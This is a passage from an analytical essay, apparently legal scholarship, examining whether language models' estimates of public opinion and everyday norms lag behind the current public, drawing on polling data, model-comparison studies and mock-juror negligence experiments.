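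A more informative experiment would use models with recent training cutoffs. Luo and colleagues mention families of models that other researchers have trained with a separate cutoff for each year between 2000 and 2024, mainly for work in finance. The largest has 4 billion parameters. If researchers asked every model in such a family the same survey question, they could see how many years after a change in public opinion the answers change.

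## Which period's opinions do current models give?

Researchers can use repeated surveys to date a model's answer. If a model estimates the share of Americans who support same-sex marriage, they can look up when surveys found that share. This works well while opinion moves steadily in one direction, but once opinion has turned back, the same figure can fit two different years.

### How fast opinion moves

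Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) reports that the share of American adults who want same-sex marriage to be legal rose from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2022, about 1.7 points a year, then slipped to 69% in 2024 and 65% in May 2026. A second pollster, PRRI, found a similar 67% in 2024 (*LGBTQ Rights Across All 50 States*). Most of the recent fall is among Republicans, whose support dropped from 55% in 2022 to 37%. Over about the same period, the share of Americans who find changing one's gender morally acceptable fell from 46% to 38%.

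A model whose answers matched public opinion in 2022 would therefore overstate present support for same-sex marriage by six points. An out-of-date model could now be more liberal than the public on this subject, although for most of the past thirty years it would have been more conservative.

Opinion on immigration has moved much faster. Gallup has asked since 1965 whether immigration should increase, decrease or stay at its present level. Its *June Wave 1 Final Topline* (2026) shows that the share wanting a decrease rose from 28% in 2020 to 41% in 2023 and 55% in 2024, then dropped to 30% in 2025 and 29% in 2026. The latest poll's margin of error is ±4 points, so a change of a point or two between years means little, but sampling error can't explain the 25-point fall. Republicans moved furthest, with 48% wanting a decrease, down from 88% in 2024, according to Gallup's *Americans' Support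 for Immigration Down, Still Strong*. Gallup suggests that some Republicans softened once their own party took office and began strict enforcement.

When opinion jumps and then returns, as it did here, an average over many years can be closer to current opinion than the latest figure, so newer training text is not always better. Consider a hypothetical model whose text ended in June 2024 and that had absorbed that month's opinion perfectly. A year later, it would have estimated that 55% of Americans wanted less immigration, when only 30% did. A model that averaged opinion evenly over 2016 to 2024 would have estimated 37%, which is much closer, even though that average is wrong for almost every individual year.

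Poll results also depend heavily on the exact question. In a June 2024 poll, 55% wanted less immigration, but 64% called immigration a good thing for the country. In 2026, 39% favoured deporting all immigrants living in the country illegally, and 75% favoured giving them a chance to become citizens, so some people must have favoured both. A researcher who asks a model a vague question about what Americans think of immigration could date the answer to almost any recent year, depending on which of these poll questions it matches.

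### Comparing models with three waves of a world survey

*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of current models with surveys from different years. It uses the World Values Survey, which has recorded views on politics, religion and morals in many countries since 1981, in waves roughly five years apart. Seventy-five suitable questions appeared in all of the last three waves, which ran from about 2005 to 2009, 2010 to 2014 and 2017 to 2022.

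Liu and colleagues gave each model a question with its answer options and asked what percentage of people would choose each option. The prompt did not specify a country or year. They instructed the model to go by its understanding of "how humans may respond", so the replies are estimates of what people think rather than the model's own opinions. A judge would want a similar kind of estimate from a model.

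They then scored the estimates against the real answers using the Wasserstein distance. This measures how many respondents would have to change their answer, and by how many steps along the scale, to turn one set of percentages into the other:

*score = 1 − distance ÷ (number of options − 1), averaged over all questions*

Suppose a question has four options, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and the model places 30% of people one step away from where the survey found them. The distance is 0.3, and subtracting a third of that from 1 gives a score of 0.9. A perfect match scores 1. In a separate comparison with 66 countries and regions in the latest wave, GPT-5 averaged 0.86, the highest of any model tested. On four-option questions, that is equivalent to misplacing about 41% of respondents by one step.

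For the comparison over time, Liu and colleagues kept only countries whose answers a model already matched reasonably well. As a baseline, they measured how closely the average of all countries' answers resembled each country's answers. They kept a country if the model's similarity score for it was within 0.02 of that baseline. Six places passed for GPT-5: Argentina, Hong Kong, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Uruguay. Seven passed for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, including the United States, Germany and Australia. Three older or weaker models were excluded because fewer than five countries passed for each.

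Both GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 matched the latest wave best. Their scores also varied less from country to country in that wave than in earlier ones. Liu and colleagues plot the scores by wave as a curve without printing the values, so it is hard to say how much better the latest match is.

The study offers two explanations. Post-training rewards models for answers that present-day raters like. The spread of mobile internet and social media has also left far more text from recent years than from earlier ones. Both explanations are plausible, but the study tests neither. The models may also have been trained on the published results of the latest survey wave, or on articles about them.

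The result counts against a strong version of Arbel's claim, in which models give the opinions the public held ten or fifteen years ago. If old text dominated their answers, one of the earlier waves should have fitted better. But the result doesn't rule out a lag of several years. A model in use in 2025 that was seven years behind would reflect opinion in 2018, which falls within the latest wave, so it would pass this test as easily as an up-to-date model.

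All the interviews also took place before the models' training text ended, so the comparison cannot show what happens when opinion changes after a cutoff. Liu and colleagues selected countries by their answers in the latest wave, which may have biased the result. A country that passes partly by chance in one wave will tend to fit less well in the others, whichever period the model reflects. The United States did not pass for GPT-5, so the result for that model does not show whether it is up to date on American opinion.

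### Opinions from after the cutoff

During the 2024 American presidential campaign, researchers put the same questions to about a dozen model configurations almost every day. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) compares the models' predictions of how voters would rate the candidates with five polls conducted between July and October. All nine configurations that gave usable figures for Kamala Harris overestimated her popularity. The median prediction was that about 60% of voters would view her favourably, 10 to 15 points above the polls. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo predicted more than 80%. The errors for Donald Trump were smaller, at 5 to 10 points depending on the poll.

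Old training text is a poor explanation for the error about Harris. Models with web access could have looked up current polls, but they did not do consistently better than the same models without it. Harris's ratings had also improved after she became the candidate in July, so a model whose knowledge ended in spring 2024 should have rated her too low. Models can evidently misjudge public opinion for reasons unrelated to the age of their training text. The models tested all date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of their errors is not a good guide to the errors of current models.

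*Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025) describes a test by Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has a commercial interest in showing that cheaper simulated surveys fail. Verasight surveyed 1,500 American adults in June 2025. Morris then described each of them to OpenAI's models by age, gender, race, education, income, state, ideology and party, and told the models to answer as that person. Researchers call such sessions simulated respondents. GPT-4o-mini's answers came closest to the real survey.

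Among the simulated respondents, 39% approved of Trump's performance as president and 60% disapproved, compared with 42% and 55% of the real respondents. That is fairly accurate for a model whose training text ended before Trump returned to office. The descriptions of the respondents probably helped a lot, because party predicts people's opinion of a president very well in any year. A model can be right about opinion after its cutoff if that opinion follows an old pattern.

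Morris chose another question because it seemed to fall outside the training text. It asked about limiting cities' power to pass zoning rules that prevent dense housing, part of a proposal known as the "Abundance Agenda". Among the simulated respondents, 59% supported the limit and none were unsure. Among the real respondents, 28% supported it, 43% opposed it and 29% did not know. Excluding the undecided, real support was 39%, so the model's estimate was still 20 points too high and wrongly showed majority support.

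The training cutoff may not explain this failure, because only the slogan was new. Americans had argued about zoning and the cost of housing for years before the cutoff, and the model had presumably read much of that argument. Morris points to another likely cause, which is that opinion on zoning does not follow party lines. The descriptions therefore gave the model much less information about views on zoning than about views on Trump.

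The method of questioning may also have contributed. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, questioned GPT-4o-mini in two ways on 84 topics from a 2022 survey of about 60,000 Americans. In one, the model answered twenty times as a member of a given group, such as conservative white women. In the other, it estimated what percentage of the group would choose each answer. The direct estimate was closer to the survey in 77% of cases, and the simulated individuals agreed with one another far too often. The survey predates the model's cutoff, so the study does not test for a lag, but it suggests that some of the gap between simulated respondents and the public would remain even if the training text were up to date.

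Gong and colleagues give the model's cutoff as October 2023, while Morris gives September 2024. The disagreement doesn't matter here because both dates precede the Verasight survey, but anyone studying opinion just after a cutoff would first need to establish the correct date.

Verasight's second report comes closer to testing a question on which a model's opinions could lag behind the public's. In *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2025) told GPT-5 to reason step by step and added each person's voting record and opinion of Trump's tariffs to the prompt. These additions did not reliably improve its accuracy. With all of them, GPT-5's estimate was within a point of the real survey on voting intentions for Congress, but 11.3 points off on whether the country should deport most undocumented immigrants or give them a path to legal status.

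If GPT-5 overstated support for deportation, a lag of one year could account for most of that error. Gallup found that support for deporting all immigrants living in the country illegally fell from 47% to 38% between June 2024 and June 2025, while support for a path to citizenship rose from 70% to 78%. But the two surveys are worded differently, and the first Verasight report found errors of similar size for some groups even on Trump's approval rating, so a single comparison at one date cannot show how much of the error is due to a lag.

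### Filling in missing years

In *AI-Augmented Surveys*, Kim and Lee (2023) further trained Alpaca-7B, a small language model, on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Their data covered 68,846 people and 3,110 questions from 1972 to 2021, with answers reduced to yes or no. The model learned a separate set of numbers to represent each survey year, so it could connect the same question to different answers at different times.

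Kim and Lee then hid some of the answers and had the model predict them. In one test, they removed a question's answers from one year but kept those from other years. In another, they removed the question entirely. They measured success partly by how often the model rated a randomly chosen "yes" answer as more likely to be a yes than a randomly chosen "no" answer. Random guessing would do this half the time.

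| What the model had to predict | Chance of ranking a yes above a no | National percentages within 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| A missing year of a known question | 86% | about half |
| A question it had never seen | 73% | about 12% |

Kim and Lee used the first result to estimate support for same-sex marriage in years when the survey did not ask about it. Because of the second, they warned against using predictions about new questions for important decisions. Neither task involved forecasting. The missing years mostly fell between years when the survey did ask, and a new question was one the model had not seen from any year of the survey.

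The experiment suggests that dated survey answers can largely correct a model's confusion about periods, at least for years with surveys both before and after them. A court's question about the present is harder because only earlier surveys are available. Immigration attitudes hardened every year from 2020 to 2024, and data from those years would have given a model no good basis for predicting the reversal in 2025. Kim and Lee acknowledge a related weakness in their method. It places similar questions and years close together, so it will seldom predict that one year differs sharply from those around it.

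Some of their estimates are also impossible to check. The survey asked only in 1994 and 1996 how often people refused to eat meat for moral or environmental reasons, yet the model estimated that by 2018 about 25% of Americans always or often did so. A judge could easily mistake this estimate for a survey result.

### Can post-training put a model ahead of the public?

Post-training generally uses newer material than pretraining. Raters judge a model's answers in the months before its release, and developers write or revise its principles around the same time. On subjects that come up often in post-training, the model's answers should therefore reflect more recent opinions than its pretraining text does on average, as Liu and colleagues suppose.

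Training on human preferences could also put a model's opinions ahead of the current public's. In Gallup's June 2026 poll, 44% of college graduates wanted more immigration, compared with 31% of all adults. The figure for all adults has not exceeded 34% since Gallup first asked the question in 1965. A model trained on the preferences of college graduates might therefore express more support for increasing immigration than Gallup has ever recorded among the general public. This error would be in the opposite direction from the one Arbel expects, and newer pretraining text would not remove it.

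Calling such a model "ahead" assumes that the public will follow. In 2005, a person who thought most Americans supported same-sex marriage was ahead of public opinion, as later surveys confirmed. Someone who says in 2026 that 71% support it may be four years behind, may be ahead of a recovery in support, or may just know more supporters than opponents. Researchers can't tell these cases apart from the percentage alone. For a model, they can separate the first case from the others only by checking whether it also gives 2022 answers to unrelated questions.

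So far, the evidence that post-training has this effect on opinions is indirect. The exaggerated ratings for Harris in the study by Parikh and colleagues are consistent with it, since neither old text nor a lack of web access explains them well. But pretraining on text that favoured Harris could have produced the same error. The OLMo 2 experiments by van Adrichem and colleagues showed that post-training can update a model's sense of date, but they did not cover attitudes.

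Open models such as OLMo 2 would allow a more direct test, because their developers publish versions from before and after post-training. Researchers could ask both versions to estimate the answers to the same long-running survey questions. If post-training mainly brings a model up to date, its estimates should move towards the latest survey on every subject, including those on which opinion has become more conservative. If post-training mainly teaches it the raters' or the developer's views, the estimates should move in one political direction even where the public has moved in the other. Same-sex marriage and changing one's gender would be good subjects for this test, because acceptance of both has fallen since 2022.

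### The missing comparison

None of these studies follows one question through several versions of a model, using surveys taken before and after each version's cutoff. Liu and colleagues use several survey waves, but none from after the cutoffs. Parikh and colleagues and the Verasight reports include later opinions, but they do not compare versions in a way that separates the effect of the cutoff from the effects of other changes between versions.

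Gallup's immigration question shows what such a study could find. In the table below, the second column gives the share of Americans who wanted less immigration in the summer when a model's training text ended. A model that had fully learned current opinion would produce this figure. The third column is the average of that summer's poll and those of the eight years before it. A model would produce roughly this average if it weighted old and new text equally and the text matched the polls.

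| Training text ends | Gallup figure at the time | Nine-year average | Gallup figure a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 41% | 34% | 55% |
| Summer 2024 | 55% | 37% | 30% |
| Summer 2025 | 30% | 36% | 29% |

As the training cutoff moved forward, estimates from up-to-date models would jump from 41% to 55% and then fall to 30%, while estimates from blending models would stay between 34% and 37%. This difference is large enough to detect even with noisy answers. A model strongly shaped by post-training might instead give a low figure at every cutoff.

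The researchers would have to switch off web search and use Gallup's exact wording. They would also need a few questions on which opinion had not changed, because new versions of a model often answer differently for reasons unrelated to public opinion. The later surveys would have to be too recent for the model to have read their results.

Even this study would mostly cover politics and morals, because pollsters have asked the same questions on those subjects for decades. Long survey series on what counts as ordinary care, such as whether to visit a relative with a cough or leave a dog in a car, are much rarer. A model could therefore match current opinion on same-sex marriage but still reflect opinions that are years out of date on the kind of conduct that decides a negligence claim.

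## Do models reflect a majority at all?

Arbel expects a model to give whatever view is common in its training text. Most people share that view only if the people who wrote the text resemble the public, they write what they think, and post-training roughly preserves the balance of opinion.

### The case for majority patterns

*Majoritarian Signals* (Hacohen and Elkin-Koren, 2026) makes the fullest legal case that models carry the views of majorities. The term means patterns in a model's output that reflect the most common usages, norms or expectations. The paper treats these patterns as possible evidence because many legal standards already depend on what is common, whereas legal scholars had mostly treated them as a bias to remove. For example, a trademark loses its protection once the public uses it as the ordinary word for a product, and courts may fill gaps in a contract with the terms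 most parties would have agreed to. Courts now establish such facts with dictionaries, surveys and experts, all of which have faults, so a signal from a model need only add something useful to them.

To show how training produces the signals, Hacohen and Elkin-Koren describe an earlier experiment in which they and their colleagues trained an image model from scratch on 10,000 pictures, each showing either two or ten circles. The model then generated 1,000 new pictures. Some contained other numbers of circles, but two and ten were still strongly favoured. What is frequent in the training material therefore tends to be frequent in the output. The experiment could not show whether it is also frequent in the world, because the researchers had invented the training pictures.

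In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) compared models with people. They combined 37 behaviours with 15 settings to get 555 situations, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. In January 2023, 555 Americans each rated 50 of these situations from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers later asked four models to estimate the average rating for every situation.

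GPT-4.5's estimates were off by 0.68 points on average. None of the 555 participants' ratings were as close to the group's average. The typical error was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.81 for GPT-5 and 0.87 for Claude Sonnet 4, and each did better than at least 98% of the participants.

The comparison favors the models, because they estimated an average while the participants gave their own ratings. A participant who sees nothing wrong with crying on a bus counts as inaccurate if most others disagree. Strimling and colleagues reply that people who rate appropriateness mostly report what they think the shared norm is. A fairer test would ask people to guess the average too. Even so, errors of less than a point on this scale are good evidence that models have learned what Americans in general consider appropriate. Most of these norms probably change slowly, so the result is little help in judging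 whether models lag behind changing norms.

An average can also hide the absence of a majority. Participants gave kissing at the movies a mean rating of 4.57, almost exactly the middle of the scale. That mean could come from widespread indifference or from two opposed groups of similar size. A court that wants to know what most people accept needs to see how the answers were distributed.

### Opinions missing from the text

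People who write a lot online are not a representative sample of the public. Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, had four models predict how willing people in 125 countries believe others are to contribute money to climate action. The best predictions were within about 5 percentage points of Gallup's figures on average, but accuracy fell in poorer countries where fewer people are online, probably because these populations write less of the training text. Within one country, models could similarly be less accurate about people who never post than about people who post every day. Hacohen and Elkin-Koren add that most of the training text is in English, and that organised propaganda can make a view look more common online than it is.

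The climate study found that most people support climate action but underestimate how many others do. People write about both their own views and what they suppose everyone else thinks, so a model trained on their text can learn their mistaken beliefs about public opinion. A judge who asks a model what ordinary people find acceptable wants the public's actual views, but might get those mistaken beliefs instead.

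Writers also leave out what everyone takes for granted. Hacohen and Elkin-Koren cite Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme, who used a program to collect general facts from a large body of text. The program found almost a million statements implying that a person may have eyes, and fewer than 1,600 implying that a person may have a spleen. Writers probably leave out ordinary care too. Few people write about checking a mirror before changing lanes, but a crash may lead to a news report, a forum thread and a lawsuit.

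Hacohen and Elkin-Koren accept that current models can partly compensate for what texts leave unstated by inferring it from context. The results of Strimling and colleagues support this, since their study included norms that hardly anybody writes about, such as whether one may do a jigsaw puzzle in a bar. But some of the largest errors in that study look like missed assumptions. Participants rated reading in church at 6.4, while Claude Sonnet 4 estimated 2.4. Strimling and colleagues suggest that the participants were thinking of hymns and scripture, while the models' estimates fit somebody reading a private book. All four models rated kissing at the movies between 1.5 and 3 points too high, perhaps because films and novels show the couple more often than the people they annoy.

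The models also tended to err in the same direction. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60, where 1 would mean an identical pattern. Hacohen and Elkin-Koren suggest combining several models' answers, and Judge Newsom was reassured by the common core he found in such answers. But combining answers removes only the errors that the models do not share.

### Changes made in post-training

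Curl, Henderson and colleagues (2025), in *Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text*, argue that post-training moves models much further from ordinary usage than training on web text does. A small number of academics, industry researchers and foreign data workers write most of the post-training examples, and other models generate a growing share. Curl and colleagues trace ChatGPT's frequent use of "delve" to workers in Nigeria and Kenya, where the word is more common in business English. The word is harmless, but an unusual view of what counts as careful or polite could enter a model in the same way. *Position* (2026), a paper about which values developers should train into models, makes a similar objection to training on "aggregate preference", which in practice means the preferences of whichever raters a company happened to pay.

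Developers sometimes change a model's output deliberately. Curl and colleagues report that Grok 3 had instructions to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. The company blamed an employee and withdrew the instructions. Hacohen and Elkin-Koren discuss Google's attempt to correct an imbalance in its training material by making Gemini's pictures of people more diverse. The resulting pictures, which included Black Founding Fathers, did not match any period.

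On political questions, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) described a liberal lean in models tuned on human feedback. Gong and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini's estimates were less accurate for conservative groups than for moderates. Arbel also concedes that models "are not raw public-opinion pollsters", because post-training distorts the size of their responses even when the direction is right. In one of Arbel's experiments, eight models judged a hidden fee in a consumer contract. Five answered more like lay people and three more like legally trained people, but this split could easily be due to chance.

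Models also give less varied answers than people do, which can create a majority where none exists. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) cites a finding that when a question offered "not sure" as an answer, people chose it 16% of the time and simulated respondents 4%. If 45% of the public favour a rule, 39% oppose it and 16% are unsure, a simulation that cuts the unsure share to 4% and splits the other 12 points equally between the two sides would show 51% support.

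Accurate totals can hide large errors about the groups that make them up. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) simulated American voters. Claude's error for the whole electorate never exceeded 3.1 points, but it reached 10.8 points for some large groups. Claude made the same mistakes about the same voters on every run.

### Twenty-five reasonable amounts

Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, tested models on the kind of judgment Arbel has in mind. They used 25 questions that ask for a number, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat, or how many weeks a builder may overrun. Thirteen of the questions came from an earlier survey by the legal scholar Kevin Tobia. They recruited 500 people online and asked about half of them for the reasonable amount and the rest for the ideal amount. They then put the "reasonable" questions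 to 26 models from six companies, 20 times each. Patel and colleagues told both the people and the models to imagine they were judging in a legal setting.

Patel and colleagues conclude that the models tracked human judgment fairly well. They found no significant difference of any kind on construction delays or on how many inappropriate comments a colleague may make before someone should report them. The models' answers were significantly higher or lower than people's on 19 of the 25 questions, but the difference was very large on only four of those. The spread of answers differed significantly on 20 questions, usually because the models agreed with one another much more than people did. Nearly all the models' answers put a landlord's notice at 24 hours, and their usual price for a permit to demonstrate in a park was $50.

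The largest gaps often favoured the government or companies. The table gives the median answers, meaning half were higher and half lower.

| Reasonable amount | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Share of a car maker's profits spent on extra safety | 15% | 5% |
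| Chance that a company liable for pollution will pollute again | 50% | 30% |
| Length of a ban on working for a competitor | 6 months | 12 months |

The models also allowed police to track a suspect's car by GPS without a warrant for twice as long as people did. Patel and colleagues write that no typical answer from the models was wildly different from the human one, but that is hard to accept when the model and human answers on detention differ by a factor of nine.

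Existing law could explain some of these answers better than sympathy for the government does. American immigration law generally gives the authorities 90 days to remove someone after a final order, and several states require landlords to give 24 hours' notice. A model may repeat the legal figure as the reasonable one, especially when the prompt mentions a legal setting. The answer would then reflect the views of legislators, which lay people may never have shared. This would be a serious fault in a tool meant to show judges what lay people think.

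Patel and colleagues also examined which group's answers were most like the models' answers. They measured how similar each group's profile of 25 answers was to the models' profile, on a scale where 1 is the closest match.

| Similarity to the models | More similar group | Less similar group |
|---|---|---|
| Education | Bachelor's degree or higher: 0.706 | Less education: 0.687 |
| Ethnicity | White: 0.702 | Non-white: 0.686 |
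| Age | 45 and over: 0.706 | 18 to 44: 0.691 |
| Gender | Men: 0.702 | Women: 0.695 |

All four differences are statistically significant but small. Patel and colleagues calculated them from thousands of simulated pairings, enough to make even a trivial difference significant. Human groups also disagreed little, with significant differences on only three questions. So, at least on most of these questions, if a model answers slightly more like educated white men than like other people, its answers don't reflect a view peculiar to them.

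The result for age seems to conflict with earlier work, cited in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, in which Americans aged 65 and over were among the groups whose opinions models reflected least well. Both findings can be true, because only about one in six of the "older" people in the study by Patel and colleagues had reached 65. The sample was also unusually well educated. About 59% of those who answered the "reasonable" questions had at least a bachelor's degree, so models that closely match this sample may not closely match the public.

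### A past majority or never a majority

Hacohen and Elkin-Koren admit that training data are often outdated and give an example from image generation. In 2022, women appeared in only 3% of one model's pictures of judges, although more than a third of American judges were women. This looks like a lag, since the proportion of women on the bench was once close to zero and so must have been about 3% at some point.

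Finding a past year that matches a model's output proves little, because any quantity that has risen from almost nothing has passed through every lower figure. Photographs captioned "judge" may never have represented the judiciary accurately, for instance if photographers and picture editors preferred men who fitted the stereotype. The model may also have exaggerated a smaller imbalance, since a program that favours the most typical image of a judge will seldom draw a less typical one. Hacohen and Elkin-Koren also mention a model that associated "social services" with non-white people, when most Americans receiving food stamps were white. That association may have been false in every year for which photographs exist.

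Part of a model's error may therefore be lag, and part may be a lasting skew, meaning a difference from the public that existed even in the period the model reflects:

*total error = (past opinion − present opinion) + (model's estimate − past opinion)*

A model's error in estimating public approval can be split into lag and skew. Lag is the difference between public opinion today and in the period the model reflects, and skew is the difference between the model's estimate and public opinion in that period. Suppose 57% of people now approve of something and a model puts approval at 43%, an error of −14 points. If approval was 43% in the period the model reflects, the error is all lag. If it was already 57%, the error is all skew, and if it was 50%, each accounts for half. Comparing the model's estimate with a survey of today's public gives only the total error.

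The difference matters because newer training text, or a correction for how far opinion has moved since the old text was written, can reduce a lag. Neither will remove a skew if the same sorts of people keep writing the text and rating the answers. Removing a skew requires evidence from the people missing from those groups. The two errors can also cancel out. If old text puts a model 10 points behind the public and its raters put it 10 points ahead, its estimate will be correct. Replacing the old text will then make the estimate 10 points too high.

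Researchers could separate lag from skew by using questions on which opinion has not changed. On those questions the lag is zero however old the text is, so any error must be skew. Some of the necessary surveys of everyday conduct already exist. Strimling and colleagues took their method from a study that Price and Bouffard published in 1974, and Tobia's survey dates from 2018. Where the questions overlap, researchers could check whether the models' errors lean towards the older answers. If the public of 1974 also disliked kissing at the movies, the models' tolerance of it probably does not come from that period.

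## What happens to judgments of negligence when norms change?

Whether someone was careless often depends on what other people in the same position do. A court that asks a language model whether someone was careless may therefore be relying on the model's estimate of how common a precaution is, even if the court didn't ask about that directly. That estimate can go out of date within a few years, and experiments suggest it could greatly affect the answer.

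### Cost and custom

One way to decide whether someone should have taken a precaution is to compare its cost with the harm it would prevent. Judge Learned Hand put this comparison into algebra in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose from its moorings. Under what lawyers now call the Hand formula, a person is negligent for omitting a precaution if

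*B < P × L*

where B is the burden of taking the precaution, P is the probability of an accident without it, and L is the size of the loss. If safer trucks would prevent $50,000 of expected accident costs, a haulage firm that refuses to pay an extra $25,000 for them is negligent. A firm that refuses to pay an extra $75,000 is not.

Courts also look at what people usually do. The classic statement on custom comes from Hand (1932), in *The T.J. Hooper*. Two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York in March 1928, and each lost a barge in a gale off New Jersey. The weather bureau broadcast forecasts twice a day, but neither tug had a working radio. The radios on board belonged to the masters personally, and only one company on that coast supplied its tugs with sets. Hand held the tugs' owner liable. He accepted that "in most cases reasonable prudence is in fact common prudence",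 but held that common practice is never strictly the measure of prudence, because a whole trade may be slow to adopt a new device.

Following custom is therefore evidence that a defendant took reasonable care, and departing from it is evidence of negligence, but neither settles the case. Jaeger (2021) points out in *The Empirical Reasonable Person* that the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, keeps this rule even though it otherwise leans towards Hand's cost comparison.

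It can be hard to establish what the custom is. A student case brief, also titled *The T.J. Hooper*, reports a finding, apparently by the trial court, that coastal tugs almost universally used radio. On appeal, Hand found "no custom at all", because some tugs had sets and others did not. He thought this was enough to decide the case, because the owners who had bought radios were right and the others were too slack.

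On that reasoning, an out-of-date model might do little harm. If 70% of firms now take a precaution and the model's estimate is 30%, even 30% adoption would show that the precaution is practical and that some firms think it necessary. The risk is greater when a precaution has spread so recently that it barely appears in the training text.

The Hand formula has the same problem, because costs and known risks also change. A model trained mostly on older text might overstate the price of a safety device that has become cheap, or understate a danger that researchers have only recently measured. Llama 3.1, for example, understated the danger of lead in workers' blood by applying an older, less protective limit.

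### What influenced Jaeger's mock jurors

Jaeger tested whether lay people judging negligence care more about custom or cost. Ninety-nine Americans, recruited online, acted as jurors in four invented cases in which a company had declined to take a precaution that would have prevented an injury. They read that either 10% or 90% of companies in that position would have taken the precaution, and that it cost either 50% or 150% of the expected loss. Every participant saw all four combinations.

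They gave a verdict and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 10. Jaeger combined the two answers into what the article calls a 21-point scale, from 0 (complete confidence that the company was not negligent) to 21 (complete confidence that it was).

Companies that had skipped a common precaution received an average rating of 15.25, compared with 10.27 for those that had skipped a rare one, a difference of 4.98 points. The cost of the precaution made a difference of 1.11 points, which was not statistically significant. 77% of participants found the company negligent when the precaution was common, compared with 49% when it was rare.

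The difference in cost may have been too small to notice. Jaeger widened it in a second experiment, with 111 people, in which the precaution cost either a ninth of the expected loss or nine times as much. Cost still had no detectable effect, while the effect of commonness fell to 3.02 points.

Two further experiments left out cost and varied only the share of people who would have avoided the accident. The second of these was about individuals, such as someone who failed to see or remember something in time. Its average ratings were as follows.

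| Share who would have avoided the accident | Average negligence rating |
|---|---|
| 0% | 6.6 |
| 10% | 6.8 |
| 25% | 9.0 |
| 50% | 9.9 |
| 90% | 13.7 |

The ratings rise roughly in a straight line, with no obvious jump at 50%, so any error in an outdated figure changes the average rating. If jurors cared only about what most people do, the error would matter only when it put the figure on the wrong side of 50%. Some individuals did seem to apply a threshold, however. In the same experiment, 18 of the 53 participants gave verdicts that fitted one above 25%, at around half or higher.

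Jaeger acknowledges that jurors in real trials seldom hear an exact percentage. Other considerations also mattered, since 42% of participants in the first experiment found negligence even when the precaution was both rare and not worth its cost.

### Arbel's simulated jurors

Arbel repeated Jaeger's first experiment with language models in place of people. A model that sees several versions of a case in one conversation may adjust its answers to make them consistent, or to fit the result the experimenter seems to hope for. Arbel avoided the first problem by giving each case to a fresh session with no memory of the others, and treated the sessions as separate participants. Because a score of 15 from a model may not mean the same thing as a 15 from a person, Arbel tested whether the models' ratings moved in the same direction as people's when the facts changed.

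In half of the planned trials, the model played an assigned character, which Arbel calls a persona, and in the other half it answered without one. One sample persona is a 61-year-old Hispanic woman with a high school education who owns her home and leans Democrat.

Arbel lists eight models for the project as a whole. Four come from American companies (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 Chat, Grok-4-Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro), three from Chinese companies (Qwen 3 Max, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2), and one from a French company (Mistral Medium). The negligence study used seven models. It had 99 personas and four cases, run with and without personas, for a total of 5,544 planned trials, of which 5,529 gave usable answers.

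| Participants | Effect of commonness | Effect of cost |
|---|---|---|
| People (Jaeger) | 4.98 points | 1.11 points, not significant |
| Models with personas (Arbel) | 9.71 points | 4.41 points |
| Models without personas (Arbel) | 8.50 points | 6.75 points |

Arbel emphasises that models, like people, gave more weight to common practice than to cost, although legal textbooks teach the reverse. With personas, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model that did not. Arbel takes the result as a sign that models have learned from how ordinary people talk about carelessness, and reports that effects also ran in the same direction for models and people in the studies of consent and hidden fees.

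For an outdated model, the size of the effect matters more than the order. Commonness affected the models' judgments almost twice as strongly as those of Jaeger's participants. Arbel added personas partly for realism, and they brought the effect of cost closer to the human result but moved the effect of commonness further from it. The effect of commonness also varied by model, from 7.42 points for Mistral Medium to 6.23 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is within the margin of error of the human result.

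"Twice as strongly" is also approximate because the human figure varies. The gap between the 10% and 90% conditions in Jaeger's four experiments was 5.0, 3.0, 4.0 and 6.9 points, and was largest in the cases about individuals. The models' average gap of 9.71 points is larger than all of these, so the models probably do overreact, but how much depends on the kind of case.

Running more sessions doesn't make the evidence much more general. Hundreds of sessions with one model give a precise estimate of how that model answers, but they aren't equivalent to answers from hundreds of independent people, and the study covers only seven models. Jaeger's article, which includes the case descriptions and results, also came out well before these models' training cutoffs, so the models may have been trained on it, as Arbel concedes. Newer models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, may react more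 or less strongly than the seven tested.

### The effect of an outdated belief

Arbel's article does not connect the size of this effect with the democratic lag. Taken together, they suggest that a model could magnify an outdated belief about what other people do. If ratings rise in a straight line with commonness, the error is easy to calculate:

*error in the rating = (share the model assumes − actual share) × points per percentage point*

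The experiments compared 10% with 90%, a gap of 80 percentage points. Arbel's models with personas therefore moved by about 0.12 points for each percentage point, and Jaeger's participants by about 0.06.

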